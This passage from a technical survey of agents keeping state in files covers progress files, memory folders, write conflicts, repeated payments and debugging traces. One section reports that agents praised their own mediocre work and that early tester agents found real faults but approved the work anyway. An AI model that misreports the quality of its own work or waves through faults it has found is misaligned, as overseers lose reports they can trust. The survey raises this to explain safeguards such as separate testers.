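| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 papers (15–80) | 3.2 papers (1–7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 papers (80–80) | 21.1 papers (20–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 papers (80–80) | 27.7 papers (11–77) |

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of file state, because the model and the task stayed the same. It is also evidence about reliability, because both stronger models finished the list in every run with files, while Sonnet with a compressed history covered 77 papers in one run and only 11 in another.

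The task suits files unusually well, though, because it consists of 80 separate items and the agent mainly has to remember which ones it has finished. A program that looped over the list might have achieved the same coverage. The score also doesn't measure how good the summaries are.

File access alone was not enough. Claude Code can read and write files, but with the same Sonnet model it averaged 29.1 papers, close to the result for the version without file state. The important difference may be that InfiAgent's harness rebuilds the context from the folder at every step, whether or not the model opens the files. Yu and colleagues caution that commercial agents may also stop early to save time or money.

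The other InfiAgent experiment provides little evidence about files because it had no version without file state for comparison. InfiAgent with the 20-billion-parameter model scored 41.45 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports, and ranked 13th of the 29 systems listed. Most of the systems above it used much larger models.

*MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the selection to the model. The agent replaces its history with a short summary and a list of labels, each with a description. The full text goes into an archive under those labels, and the agent can retrieve any item exactly. The archive is a database, but a folder of named files could work the same way.

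In one example, an agent investigating a software bug condenses six steps of work, about 5,400 tokens, into a 300-token summary. One label, `ctx_units_code_excerpt_002`, points to the faulty lines of code. To archive a passage, the model can give three short phrases from its start, middle and end, and the harness copies everything between them. Because the model doesn't retype the passage, it can't introduce errors into it.

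This arrangement limits the size of the working context. If the summary has at most S tokens and the agent retrieves at most B items of at most L tokens each, the context never exceeds S + BL tokens. With a 300-token summary and three 1,000-token items, the limit is 3,300 tokens, however long the history becomes. Wang and colleagues also prove that the agent can decide as well as one that sees the full history, provided that it can always use the summary to find the items it needs. This condition is hard to meet because a poor description can cause the agent to miss the right item in the archive.

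They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to manage this archive in a modified version of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent could look around the room only once, and the harness cut its summaries to 300 tokens, so it had to retrieve details from the archive. Training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the largest working context from 16,934 tokens to 9,634. The trained agent retrieved items six or seven times per task, compared with about once before training.

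Both agents had the archive, so these figures measure the effect of training, not of the archive. Some of the gain probably came from learning the household tasks themselves. Comparing the trained agent with one that had the same training but only a summary would have shown how much the archive contributed.

An internal Anthropic test suggests that clearing the context can matter more than keeping notes in files. The test, described in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, used agents that search for information. Automatically removing old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding a folder of notes raised the improvement to 39%. Clearing therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain, although Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the scores behind these percentages. A search agent can often look up a lost fact again, so files may matter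 more when results are hard or impossible to reproduce.

### Passing work between agents

Agents can also use files to pass work from one to another. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing research reports in which one agent collects the evidence and another writes. The first agent saves web pages in a `sources` folder and writes notes in a `knowledge_base` folder, citing a saved page for each statement. An index describes how the notes are organized. The second agent can't search the web, so it has to work from these files. It writes one section per session.

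The agent tracks its work in three kinds of control files: a list of tasks, a checklist of requirements and a log. In an example about driver-assistance systems, the agent ended its first session by logging that it lacked official documents from UN and US regulators. In the second session it couldn't open the regulators' pages, so it noted that the next session should try direct PDF links and copies on other sites. In the third it added UN material. Without the log, the agent might have missed the gap or retried the same broken links in later sessions.

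Both agents read and edit files through structured calls, so this is another system that uses files without code actions. On DeepResearch Bench, the system scored 52.76 with GPT-5, compared with 50.60 for an open-source LangChain research agent using the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 52.51, compared with 50.92 for the best rival.

Its lead was larger on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions with checkable answers. Zhu and colleagues report that on a sample of 100 questions, it scored 68.0% with GPT-5, against 54.9% for OpenAI's own harness. They say all scores are averages of three runs, but three runs of 100 questions can't average 54.9%, so that score probably comes from a different test.

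They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5:

| Version | Report quality |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.76 |
| No control files, and one flat note instead of organized folders | 48.69 |
| Whole report written in one go | 47.63 |
| One agent for both research and writing | 42.41 |

The version in the second row still kept a note and a draft on disk, so its four-point loss shows the value of organizing the files rather than of having them. The ten-point loss in the last row has more than one possible cause, because the single agent also had only three sessions for everything, while the full system had three for research and as many as it needed for writing. Zhu and colleagues say they ran these tests on ten sampled questions, but the full system's score is identical to its score on all 100, so the versions may not have been tested on the same questions.

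When the first agent had ten research sessions instead of three, its reports improved on every measure except readability, which peaked at five sessions. The agent found most of the new sources by the fifth session. Saved files made the extra sessions useful because the agent could start each one from the gaps it had found in the previous one.

Anthropic's harness for long-running agents splits the work into sessions. In the first session, an initializer agent creates a script that starts the application, a progress file called `claude-progress.txt`, and a git repository, which records successive versions of the files. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a `"passes"` field initially set to `false`.

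Every later session starts with an empty context. A coding agent reads the progress file and the git history to learn where the project stands, makes some progress, and leaves working code and a note for the next session. The feature list addresses both failures Anthropic had seen. The agent can choose a small piece of work from the list, and it can check which features still fail before declaring the job finished. According to the PyPI page for a package with this design, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes, and 200 features take many hours.

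Anthropic offers this as engineering experience and reports no success rates, so nobody can tell how much the files, the feature list and the new prompts each contributed. Its later work shows that part of the design depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early, so Anthropic stopped clearing the context between sessions and relied on compaction again. The agents still communicated through files. Before each stage of work, one agent wrote down what it would build and how to test it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal. For one stage, they agreed on 27 tests.

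A developer who upgrades to a new model should therefore test again whether clearing the context still helps. The reason for saving state is less likely to change with the model, since even a better model can't recover a conversation that a crash has destroyed.

### Training models to keep working files

Most of these systems prompt the model to take good notes. Luo and colleagues instead used a reinforcement learning method they call CAMG-RL. It rewards the model for completing tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, including taking useful notes.

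They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in four settings. In Shop, it made six linked purchases and lost its conversation after each one. In Coding, it fixed bugs. In DeepResearch, it answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and in AutoResearch, it built machine-learning models. They gave the same amount of training to two rival designs. CompactionRL learned to summarize its history within the context, and AgeMem learned to use six special memory tools. Each design then attempted 128 new tasks per setting:

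| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with files | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| AgeMem | 16.7% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 25.3% |
| CompactionRL | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

The 37-point gain over the untrained model reflects both better use of files and more practice at the tasks, so the 6.4-point lead over CompactionRL is a better estimate of what files add to a trained model. Both methods scored close to the maximum in Shop, so that lead came from the other three settings.

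A single handover note didn't provide this advantage. When Luo and colleagues trained a model that could keep only `CONTINUATION.md` as memory, it averaged 41.8%, below CompactionRL. In the full method, the model could also keep other notes and refer to them from that file. This suggests that an agent needs both a short account of its progress and somewhere to store details.

Another test changed only the content of the files. Luo and colleagues blanked the trained agent's saved notes the first time the harness replaced the context, which reduced average success by 14.1 points. Replacing the notes with ones from an unrelated task reduced it by 11.5 points. The agent was therefore using what it had written, and its success was not only due to training having made it better at the tasks.

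Luo and colleagues also found evidence that models have learned file commands better than special memory tools. Before training the agent, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each action. For storing, retrieving, revising and removing information, the model always assigned higher probability to file commands than to AgeMem's equivalents, and giving the file tool an unfamiliar name made almost no difference. After training, the file-based agent voluntarily stored a fact, retrieved it and used it in 20.9% of episodes, up from 8.0% early in training. AgeMem never completed this sequence.

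The training also raised scores on other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.6% to 15.8%, and a 9-billion-parameter version rose from 14.8% to 27.6%. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, both models gained about 4.5 points, which appears to be one extra competition out of 22. These models are far weaker than the ones companies use for long jobs, which already take useful notes when prompted. The experiment doesn't show how much the same training would help a large model.

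### False notes

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if one step writes a false result to a file and no check catches it, later steps may build on the error. Clearing the context can make this worse, because the agent no longer has the evidence that contradicts the false result.

In one of the successful examples from Luo and colleagues, the agent wrote an incorrect note. After buying a cake mix and frosting, it wrote that its third purchase was a cake base, although the task called for food colouring. The agent still completed all six purchases, probably because the shop itself presents each new request. In a task without such reminders, the same mistake could have led the agent to do the wrong thing.

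Anthropic found that agents also tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. It found it easier to make a separate agent sceptical than to make an agent criticize itself. The separate agent tested the running application by clicking through it instead of relying on the building agent's account. Early versions of this tester sometimes found a real fault but then justified approving the work anyway.

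The best remedy is to check each claim of progress against something outside the note. Anthropic advises agents to mark a feature complete only after testing it end to end. In the invoice job, `progress.json` could record how many invoices have been checked, and a short program could compare that with the number of lines in `results.jsonl`. To catch errors in the results themselves, the agent has to check them against the invoices and the ledger again.

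### Two agents writing to the same file

Suppose one agent checks the third batch while another checks the fourth. Both read `progress.json` when it lists 200 finished invoices. The first agent adds the third batch and saves the file. The second then adds the fourth batch to the copy it read earlier and saves that, which erases the first agent's entry without either agent receiving an error.

A different problem occurs if an agent reads the file while another is halfway through writing it. An atomic write prevents this by making the change all at once:

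```python
import json, os

with open("progress.new", "w") as f:
    json.dump(progress, f)
    f.flush()
    os.fsync(f.fileno())
os.replace("progress.new", "progress.json")
```

In an atomic write, the program saves the new version under another name, makes sure it has reached the disk, and then replaces the old file with it. Anyone who opens `progress.json` gets either the complete old version or the complete new one, even if the program crashes partway through. But an atomic write doesn't stop another agent from replacing the file with an outdated copy.

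To avoid overwriting another agent's changes, an agent needs a lock, which makes other agents wait. It must take the lock before reading the file and hold it until it has saved the change. A model may spend minutes between reading and saving, so it is better to do both in one short program that reads the current file, adds an entry and saves it. The operating system releases its own lock if the program crashes, but a marker file used as a lock can remain and block every agent.

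Some editing tools catch part of the problem. The replace command in Anthropic's memory tool works only if the file still contains the exact text the agent wants to replace. If another agent has changed that text, the edit fails and the first agent has to read the file again.

The easiest solution is often to avoid sharing files. Each agent can write to its own results file, and a program can combine them at the end. InfiAgent runs only one agent at a time, which keeps its files consistent but makes it slower on work that several agents could share.

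Version control lets agents' work overlap more. Two agents can work on separate copies of a project in git, which reports a conflict if they change the same lines in different ways. Git won't detect the problem if one agent renames a field in the results while the other writes a program that uses the old name, so the combined version still needs a test. Git also keeps earlier versions, so an agent can return to the last one that worked.

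### Repeating a payment

An agent can restore its files to an earlier version, but that doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. Suppose the accountant now wants the agent to pay every invoice that matches the ledger. Recording each payment after making it prevents most repeats after a crash, but if the agent pays A-1260 and crashes before recording the payment, it will pay that invoice again. If it records each payment before making it, a crash between the two steps leaves a supplier unpaid. Neither order is safe, because the agent can't change its own file and the bank's records at the same instant. Returning to an earlier version in git can also cause repeat payments, because it can delete the record of recent ones.

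A safer method is to save the intention first, together with a unique key:

```json
{"invoice": "A-1260", "key": "pay-A-1260", "status": "sending"}
```

The agent sends the key with the payment and changes the status to `paid` when the bank confirms it. After a crash, it looks for payments still marked `sending` and sends them again with the same keys. A payment service that supports such keys recognizes the repeated request and returns the original result instead of paying twice. The key has to come from the invoice or a saved record, since a new random key after each restart would make the repeated request look like a new payment.

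If the service doesn't support keys, the agent can search the bank's records for the invoice number before it tries again. This is less certain, because a payment still being processed may not appear yet. If the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, it should ask a person to check instead of trying again.

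## Folders of notes as memory across tasks

Some notes, such as a reminder of how a supplier writes its invoices, stay useful for months after a job ends. Keeping them is harder than keeping a progress file, because the agent has to guess what future jobs will need, and the facts may change between jobs.

### The life of one note

Suppose the accountant tells the agent in March that one supplier, Kessler, leaves sales tax out of its invoices, while the company's ledger includes it, so every Kessler invoice looks like a mismatch. The agent can use this to finish the March check, but it will start the April check with an empty context.

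The agent first has to decide that the fact is worth keeping. Later jobs can't easily recover what it leaves out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested a memory system called LightMem on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. LightMem gave the exact answer 24.2% of the time when it stored users' messages word for word, and 8.5% when it stored summaries.

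A safer design keeps a short note and the original record. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, describe a system called SoMem, in which the agent writes notes by topic and links each statement to the messages that support it. When they removed one part of the memory at a time, accuracy fell most without the original messages. In a similar format, the Kessler note might look like this:

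```markdown
---
name: Kessler
description: how to compare Kessler's invoices with the ledger
---
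## Amounts
Kessler's invoices leave out sales tax, but the ledger includes it.
Multiply the invoice amount by 1.2 before comparing.[^1]

[^1]: Time: 2026-03; Source: sessions/2026-03-12.md, message 14
```

The agent might file this as `memory/suppliers/kessler.md`. A clear name makes the file easier to find later. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents needed an average of 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had descriptive names and were all in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and were in deeply nested folders. The agents remembered nothing about the layout between sessions, so 42% of their folder listings repeated a listing from another session.

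In April, the agent has to find the note. Harnesses load some files automatically. According to *Memorix* (2026), an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which tells an agent how to work in a project, goes into the prompt in full. An instruction file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent uses files there, and the agent has to open ordinary notes itself. Some harnesses load only part of the memory. For example, the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) sees its general knowledge in full after each reset, but only a one-line summary of each past event.

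To find information about Kessler, the agent can list the `suppliers` folder and open the right file. If it has no name to look up, it can search the text of the notes. The harness in *ToFu* (2026) ranks notes with BM25, a standard formula that favours notes containing the search words and gives rare words more weight. This works well for technical notes, where an exact error message or library name is often the best clue.

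The agent reads the note and writes a program that multiplies Kessler's amounts by 1.2. If the results look wrong, it can follow the footnote back to the accountant's message.

In July, Kessler starts to include tax. The agent should keep both the old rule and the new one, and date them "until June 2026" and "from July 2026". If it added the new rule without dates, the note would contradict itself, and if it replaced the old rule, it would make mistakes when asked to recheck a March invoice. *Mem++* (2026) describes a worse case for an organization, in which a memory system overwrites an approved decision with a later proposal. SoMem reduces the risk of a bad edit by checking each edit before accepting it. For example, it keeps the old version if a link to the evidence is broken.

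In November, the company stops buying from Kessler. The agent could delete the note, but an auditor might still ask about the old invoices, so moving it to an archive folder would be safer. Many memory systems do little or no such maintenance, according to *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten such systems. The memory in these systems keeps growing and may become repetitive or out of date.

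### Searching by words, meaning or structure

Text search fails when the question and the note use different words. Embeddings address this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the list for the question, q, with the list for each note, d, often by calculating

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The result is close to 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in almost the same direction. The system returns the highest-scoring notes, perhaps the top ten.

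A relational database stores facts in tables with fixed fields, and a graph stores them as links between things, such as a supplier and its products. Both can return every matching record instead of a ranked few. Each method handles some questions about suppliers better than others:

| Method | Handles well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text search in files | "What do we know about error E-4102?" | "Who quotes prices before VAT?", because the Kessler note has "sales tax" instead |
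| Embeddings | "Who quotes prices before VAT?" | "List all 40 suppliers with special rules", if the search returns only ten notes |
| Database or graph | "List all 40 suppliers with special rules", if rules have their own field | "Which suppliers sounded annoyed about late payments?", if nobody created a field for this |

An agent can get around some of these limits. If a search for "VAT" finds nothing, it can try "tax". It can also write a program that opens every file in the `suppliers` folder and lists those with special rules, if the notes all mark such rules the same way.

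*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) measured the weakness of ranked search on questions that required a complete list, proof that something didn't exist, or a chain of links. It scored answers by F1, which is high only if an answer includes most of the correct items and few wrong ones. A graph scored 0.94 on a private set of documents and 0.90 on a public one, compared with 0.25 and 0.34 for basic retrieval. On questions that suited embeddings, the methods tied.

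The storage method may matter less when an agent only needs a few useful lessons. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) stored the same lessons in a Markdown file, a git repository, an embedding index and a graph. On 40 difficult science questions, the embedding index led to four more correct answers than no memory, while the other methods led to the same number or one fewer. On 40 math problems, all four did slightly worse than no memory. The samples were too small to show which method is best.

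### Letta's test

Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, published a well-known result in favour of files in August 2025. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory: Is a Filesystem All You Need?*, Letta put the LoCoMo conversations into files and gave an agent tools to search them. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Mem0, which sells a competing memory service, had reported 68.5% for the best version of its system.

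Letta has a commercial interest in this result because it offers a platform for building agents with memory. It didn't run Mem0's system itself, and it was in a dispute with Mem0 over a score Mem0 had published for MemGPT.

Besides plain file operations, the agent used embeddings that Letta's software created automatically for the files. The harness required the agent to search by meaning first. After that, the agent could search by exact text or try another query. The test therefore supports letting an agent search repeatedly, but it doesn't show that folders can replace embeddings.

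LoCoMo also doesn't test most of the work of keeping notes. The agent received the full conversations, so it never had to choose what to save, revise an old fact or delete anything. Letta acknowledges that LoCoMo measures retrieval rather than an agent's broader ability to manage memory.

A later experiment helps put the 74% in context. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, used 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. Three coding agents, Pi, Codex and Claude Code, searched the original conversation as a single file with their usual tools. The other methods either put the whole conversation in the prompt or retrieved parts of what they had stored. The last column includes the cost of building the memory:

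| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Total cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 74% | 92% | 95% | $17.84 |
| BM25 text search | 74% | 82% | 90% | about $2 |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% | about $37 |
| Zep, a graph memory | 43% | 51% | 87% | about $7 |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% | $6.95 |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% | $25.41 |
| Claude Code | 29% | 91% | 97% | $28.41 |

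GPT-4o mini scored 74% when it read the whole conversation, the same score that Letta reported. The tests differ in their details, but this suggests that Letta's score didn't require any special skill at remembering. GPT-4o mini was poor at using plain files. In Claude Code it almost never opened the conversation, and in Codex it answered about a quarter of the questions without opening it.

Claude Opus 5.5 searched the file much better, and Pi was more accurate and cheaper than the model that read the whole conversation. Most of Pi's lead in accuracy came from photo captions that only the coding agents could see. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on a photo, Pi got one more right. Peng ran each combination only once.

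A stronger model couldn't make up for what a weaker one had left out of a memory. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% with a Zep graph it had written itself, but 45% with one that GPT-4o mini had written. An agent that keeps the original conversation can search it again when a better model becomes available.

### What organizing the folder achieves

The conversation in Peng's experiment was a single file that nobody had to organize. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) studied the harder case, in which an agent keeps a growing folder of Markdown files in order. It divided the work into three roles:

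- A management agent adds new information and organizes the folder.
- A search agent answers questions and cites its sources.
- An execution agent carries out tasks. The system turns records of its work into reusable instructions, called skills, and keeps them in the same folder.

The study used long conversations and simulated physical tasks. It compared a folder that an agent had organized with an unedited copy of the material and with a system that retrieved passages from it.

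The main benefit of organizing a folder was that searching it took less work, roughly half as much when there was a lot of material. Organizing also takes work, so the net saving depends on how often the agent uses the folder. If organizing takes as much work as 50 searches of the unorganized material, and each later search takes half as much work as before, the agent breaks even after 100 searches.

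Organizing the notes did not improve the answers of any agent in the study, and no arrangement gave the best answers on every test. One likely reason is that a capable search agent can find the same fact in an untidy folder if it keeps looking.

The best form of memory for tasks depended on the model that used it. A strong execution agent did best with a word-for-word log of earlier attempts. A weak one did badly with the log and benefited only from skills written by the strongest management agent. A company that uses a cheap model for routine jobs might therefore use a stronger one to write that model's notes.

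As the memory grew, every management agent except the strongest became worse at keeping the folder in order. In the invoice example, the agent might put Kessler's tax rule in `suppliers/kessler.md` in March, then add a second version to `invoices/tax.md` in May. If it updates only one in July, its answer in August will depend on which file it opens.

Changing the agent's tools affected the shape of the folder as much as changing the model did. The tools ranged from a full shell to a small set of memory functions. So a model that keeps a tidy folder in one harness may not keep one in another.

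Saved memories helped every model in the study despite the growing disorder, and early ones stayed useful. This is a reason not to delete notes just because they are old.

Results from SoMem seem to conflict with the finding that organization doesn't improve answers. On LoCoMo, SoMem scored 89.0% with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 86.3% for the best rival memory system and 84.2% when the model read the full history. Accuracy also fell when Fu and colleagues removed the topic notes and left only the original messages. But this removed the notes' summaries along with their organization, so the lost content may explain the drop. SoMem's software also builds timelines and lists of links automatically, so the model has less to organize.

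Training can also make a model better at preparing a folder. In *Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent read a collection of documents, wrote files that combined information from several of them, and linked each new file to its sources. During training, it earned a reward when a second agent used the folder to answer questions correctly. On 50 new tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, this method was 33 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. The new files again added content as well as organization, but the result still suggests that ordinary agents' failure to benefit from organization isn't inherent to file memory.

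### When a memory system does worse than search

Most memory systems process information before anyone asks a question about it. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this processing is worthwhile. It compared 11 memory systems with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which splits the original text into passages and puts the closest matches to a question in the prompt.

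They call the questions that a memory system gets right and RAG gets wrong the memory benefit. The questions that RAG gets right and the memory system gets wrong are the memory tax. If each is a share of all questions, then

accuracy with memory − accuracy with RAG = benefit − tax.

For example, on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions, one round of RAG scored 77.6% with the model Qwen3.6-27B, and a system called SimpleMem scored 73.6%. The tax was 12.0 points, so SimpleMem must have gained about 8 points by finding answers that RAG missed.

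Memory systems scored higher than two rounds of RAG in only nine of the 99 comparisons that the published scores allow across three models and three benchmarks. He et al. found that the systems' processing sometimes deleted facts, and that it also made facts harder to find by splitting them across several records or rewording them. The benchmarks favour direct retrieval, since many of their questions are about facts stated in the text.

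Arranging memory as a folder tree does not prevent these losses. OpenViking, a system with this design, had the lowest score of the 11 in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On LongMemEval, it scored 23 to 40 points below RAG. These results cover only one product's processing, and an agent that could browse the original files might do much better.

Searching the original text as well as the memory helped all three systems that He and colleagues modified. SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, and its tax fell from 12.0 to 5.2 points. SoMem's links to its original messages are a similar safeguard.

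Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems and found no overall winner. Zep did best on LongMemEval when another model judged the answers, while MemOS gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. On a test of database operations, simply giving the model the full history produced the most exact outputs, but MemoChat completed the most tasks. Two of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS.

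The more structured systems could also be very slow. Zep took an average of 155 seconds per question, including the time to build its memory, while LightMem took 3.7 seconds but gave much worse answers. None of the 12 systems was an agent-managed folder of Markdown files, so the study doesn't show how such a folder would rank.

### How true notes become false

An attacker can plant a false note, but a note that was true when the agent wrote it can also mislead the agent later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes software. The agent checks a library and saves a note that the library passed. The library depends on a model, which depends on a security key. Weeks later, a notice announces that the key is no longer valid. The library would now fail the check, but the agent can't tell that from a notice that mentions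 only the key and a note that mentions only the library.

When a user asks the agent to publish the library, the memory system retrieves the note but not the notice. Wang and colleagues prove that no agent can make the right choice from the note alone, because the note would look the same if the key were still valid. The agent has to repeat the check or get more information.

Tether adds a field to each saved result that lists what the result depends on. Before showing the agent a result, the software follows these links through the whole memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the software marks the result as unsettled, and the agent checks it again.

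Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated chat histories with 2,903 decisions about whether to publish something. The table shows how often agents published items that should have failed because of something they depended on:

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
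| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, a system of linked notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Mem0 mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and repeated most of its checks. Giving the agent more to read helped less than the links did. When both the agent and the model that wrote the memory were given the entire memory of separate facts, the agent still published 25% of the failing items.

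A simpler rule is to distrust every earlier result whenever anything fails. This rule was as safe as Tether for these items but required 32% more checks. It would be less useful in a busy workplace, where something is always failing.

Tether works only if the memory records the right links. When users mentioned a dependency two sessions after the check, the agent published 22.1% of the failing items. With one smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it published 30.1%, because the model had often failed to record a link or a failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should still check everything when the links may be incomplete and even one mistake would be unacceptable.

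They didn't test Tether with Markdown files, but the same idea could work there. A note that an agent has verified a supplier's bank details might begin like this:

```yaml
fact: Kessler's bank details are correct
checked: 2026-03-12
rests_on: [contact-list-v3]
```

If the company later finds that version 3 of its contact list was wrong, a program can find every note that depends on it, mark those notes as unverified, and then search for notes that depend on them. Without the last line, the agent would have to guess which notes the bad contact list affected.

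### The case for a database

Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026) argues that teams relying on files end up rebuilding a database badly. Mem0 sells an alternative to files, but the article praises how easily a developer can open a file and see why an agent believes something. It also concedes that files work well for about 200 unchanging notes with a single user, but makes seven objections to using them for more than that.

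Its first objection is that an agent loads the whole file at the start of every session. By its estimate, 500 memories take up 15,000 tokens, while Mem0 retrieves about 2,000 tokens per question however large the memory is. The objection applies to a single `MEMORY.md` that the harness always loads, but not to a folder that the agent searches. In Peng's test, Pi read about 10,000 tokens per question, compared with 28,900 for the whole conversation.

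Mem0 also objects that text search can't match meanings. In its example, a note mentions moving a dashboard from React to Svelte, and the user later asks about a "frontend framework", a phrase that doesn't appear in the note. Supporters of files reply in two ways. *memory for coding agents* recommends a plain directory because it needs no running service or index, and coding agents have been trained extensively to search files. *Agent memory as a file format* adds search by meaning to the files, so that an agent can find the relevant pages with one call and read them all with another. Mem0 warns that developers then have to keep the search index up to date. Software can do this automatically, as Letta's does when someone uploads a file.

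The third objection is that files don't record when a fact was true. That may be so for an ordinary list of notes, but SoMem's notes include dates, and its software arranges them into a timeline. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, SoMem correctly answered 88.2% of LoCoMo's questions about time, compared with 82.2% for Mem0.

Contradictions are harder to handle. Mem0 points out that "User likes Python" and "User is switching to Rust" can sit 200 lines apart in a file, with nothing to show which is current. *Mem++* criticizes Mem0 for overwriting old facts, but Mem0 now describes a design that keeps both old and new facts and ranks the current one higher.

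Results differ on how well Mem0 handles changed facts. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of long conversations, it scored 58.8% on questions about them, compared with 48.8% for SoMem and 50.0% for a model that read the full history. But in a similar test by Zhou and colleagues, Mem0 scored 15.6%, compared with 20.0% for a model that read the full history and 44.4% for Zep. Zep records when each fact stops being valid, so its score is some evidence that a graph that tracks time helps, but not that memory services in general do.

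Mem0's strongest objections concern services with many users. It warns that with 1,000 users at once, waiting for file locks would make a service unusable. A company also has to keep one customer's notes out of another's answers. Separate files for each customer solve much of this, but shared notes need rules for who can read and change them. Databases already handle simultaneous users and access rules, which the benchmarks in this section don't test.

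The last objection is that notes in files never expire, so old ones gradually crowd out useful ones. Mem0 recommends giving less weight to memories that nobody has used for months. That could hide a rule that matters only once a year, such as how to close the annual accounts. The finding that early memories kept their value is another reason for caution about this advice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding search infrastructure only to fix retrieval failures that a team has measured. It suggests starting with a relational database that has ordinary text search and already provides dates, access controls and reliable deletion. It recommends adding embeddings if searches keep failing because people use different words for the same thing, and a graph if many questions depend on relationships between several facts.

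## Finding out what an agent did and why it failed

Fu and colleagues argue that code makes it easier to find out why an agent failed, because code can be inspected, but they don't measure the effect.

Diagnosis requires four separate abilities:

- seeing what the agent changed
- replaying the run
- locating the first mistake
- knowing why the model chose as it did

An agent's design can help with some of these and not others. For example, an accountant might see that a total is wrong, rerun the program that produced it and find the faulty line, but still not know why the model wrote that line.

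### What an investigator can examine

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends building debugging tools on traces, because that 2026 paper points out that any agent can produce one. A trace is therefore no special advantage of file-and-code agents. What they add is a set of programs and files:

| Record | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The order of the model's actions, and what it read after each one | What happened inside a program |
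| Program | The rule that the agent applied to every item | The data, and which branches ran |
| Output and traceback | What the program printed, and the line where it crashed | Bugs that don't stop the program |
| File differences | Which lines changed between two moments | Actions in other systems, such as payments |
| Version history | When each change appeared, and what it replaced | Changes made and undone between two saves |

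A program's output sometimes shows what went wrong even when nothing crashes. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to print the first 20 entries in a list of files. The list was actually one long piece of text, so the program printed 20 single characters, one per line, starting with "D", "i" and "r".

A list of changed files is less useful. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) analysed 2,500 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that the files an agent chose did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The functions it chose within those files were more informative, so an investigator needs to see the changed lines.

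The files may also disappear when a run fails. Hutter and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentStepper* that coding agents typically work on a private copy of a project and hand over their changes only if they classify the run as successful. Unless the harness saves that copy, the user gets no files from failed runs, which are the ones that most need explaining.

### One wrong total, from structured calls

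Suppose the accountant asks an agent for the total of twenty invoices from one supplier. The agent answers €48,200, but the supplier's own statement says €47,000. One of the twenty documents, A-1052, is a credit note for €600 that the supplier owes the company. The agent added this amount instead of subtracting it, so its total is €1,200 too high. The investigator doesn't know the cause yet.

If the agent made structured calls, its trace contains twenty requests, twenty results and an answer. The investigator could proceed like this:

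1. Check the requests. The agent fetched each invoice once and received no errors, so it didn't miss or repeat any.
2. Add up the amounts in the results. They come to €48,200, so the model's arithmetic was right.
3. Read the other fields. The `notes` field of A-1052 contains "credit note for A-1031".

The trace holds all the data needed for the diagnosis. It also proves that the words "credit note" were in the model's context when it answered.

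The log doesn't include the calculation. If the logged amounts had come to €47,900, the investigator would know that the model had added wrongly, but perhaps not which amount it had misread or left out. The third step also gets harder as the job grows. With 400 invoices, the investigator would want to search the log for a word such as "credit", but would have to suspect the cause already to know which word to search for.

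### The same total, from code and files

A file-and-code agent might have saved and run this program:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from tools import get_invoice

total = 0
for number in Path("batch.txt").read_text().split():
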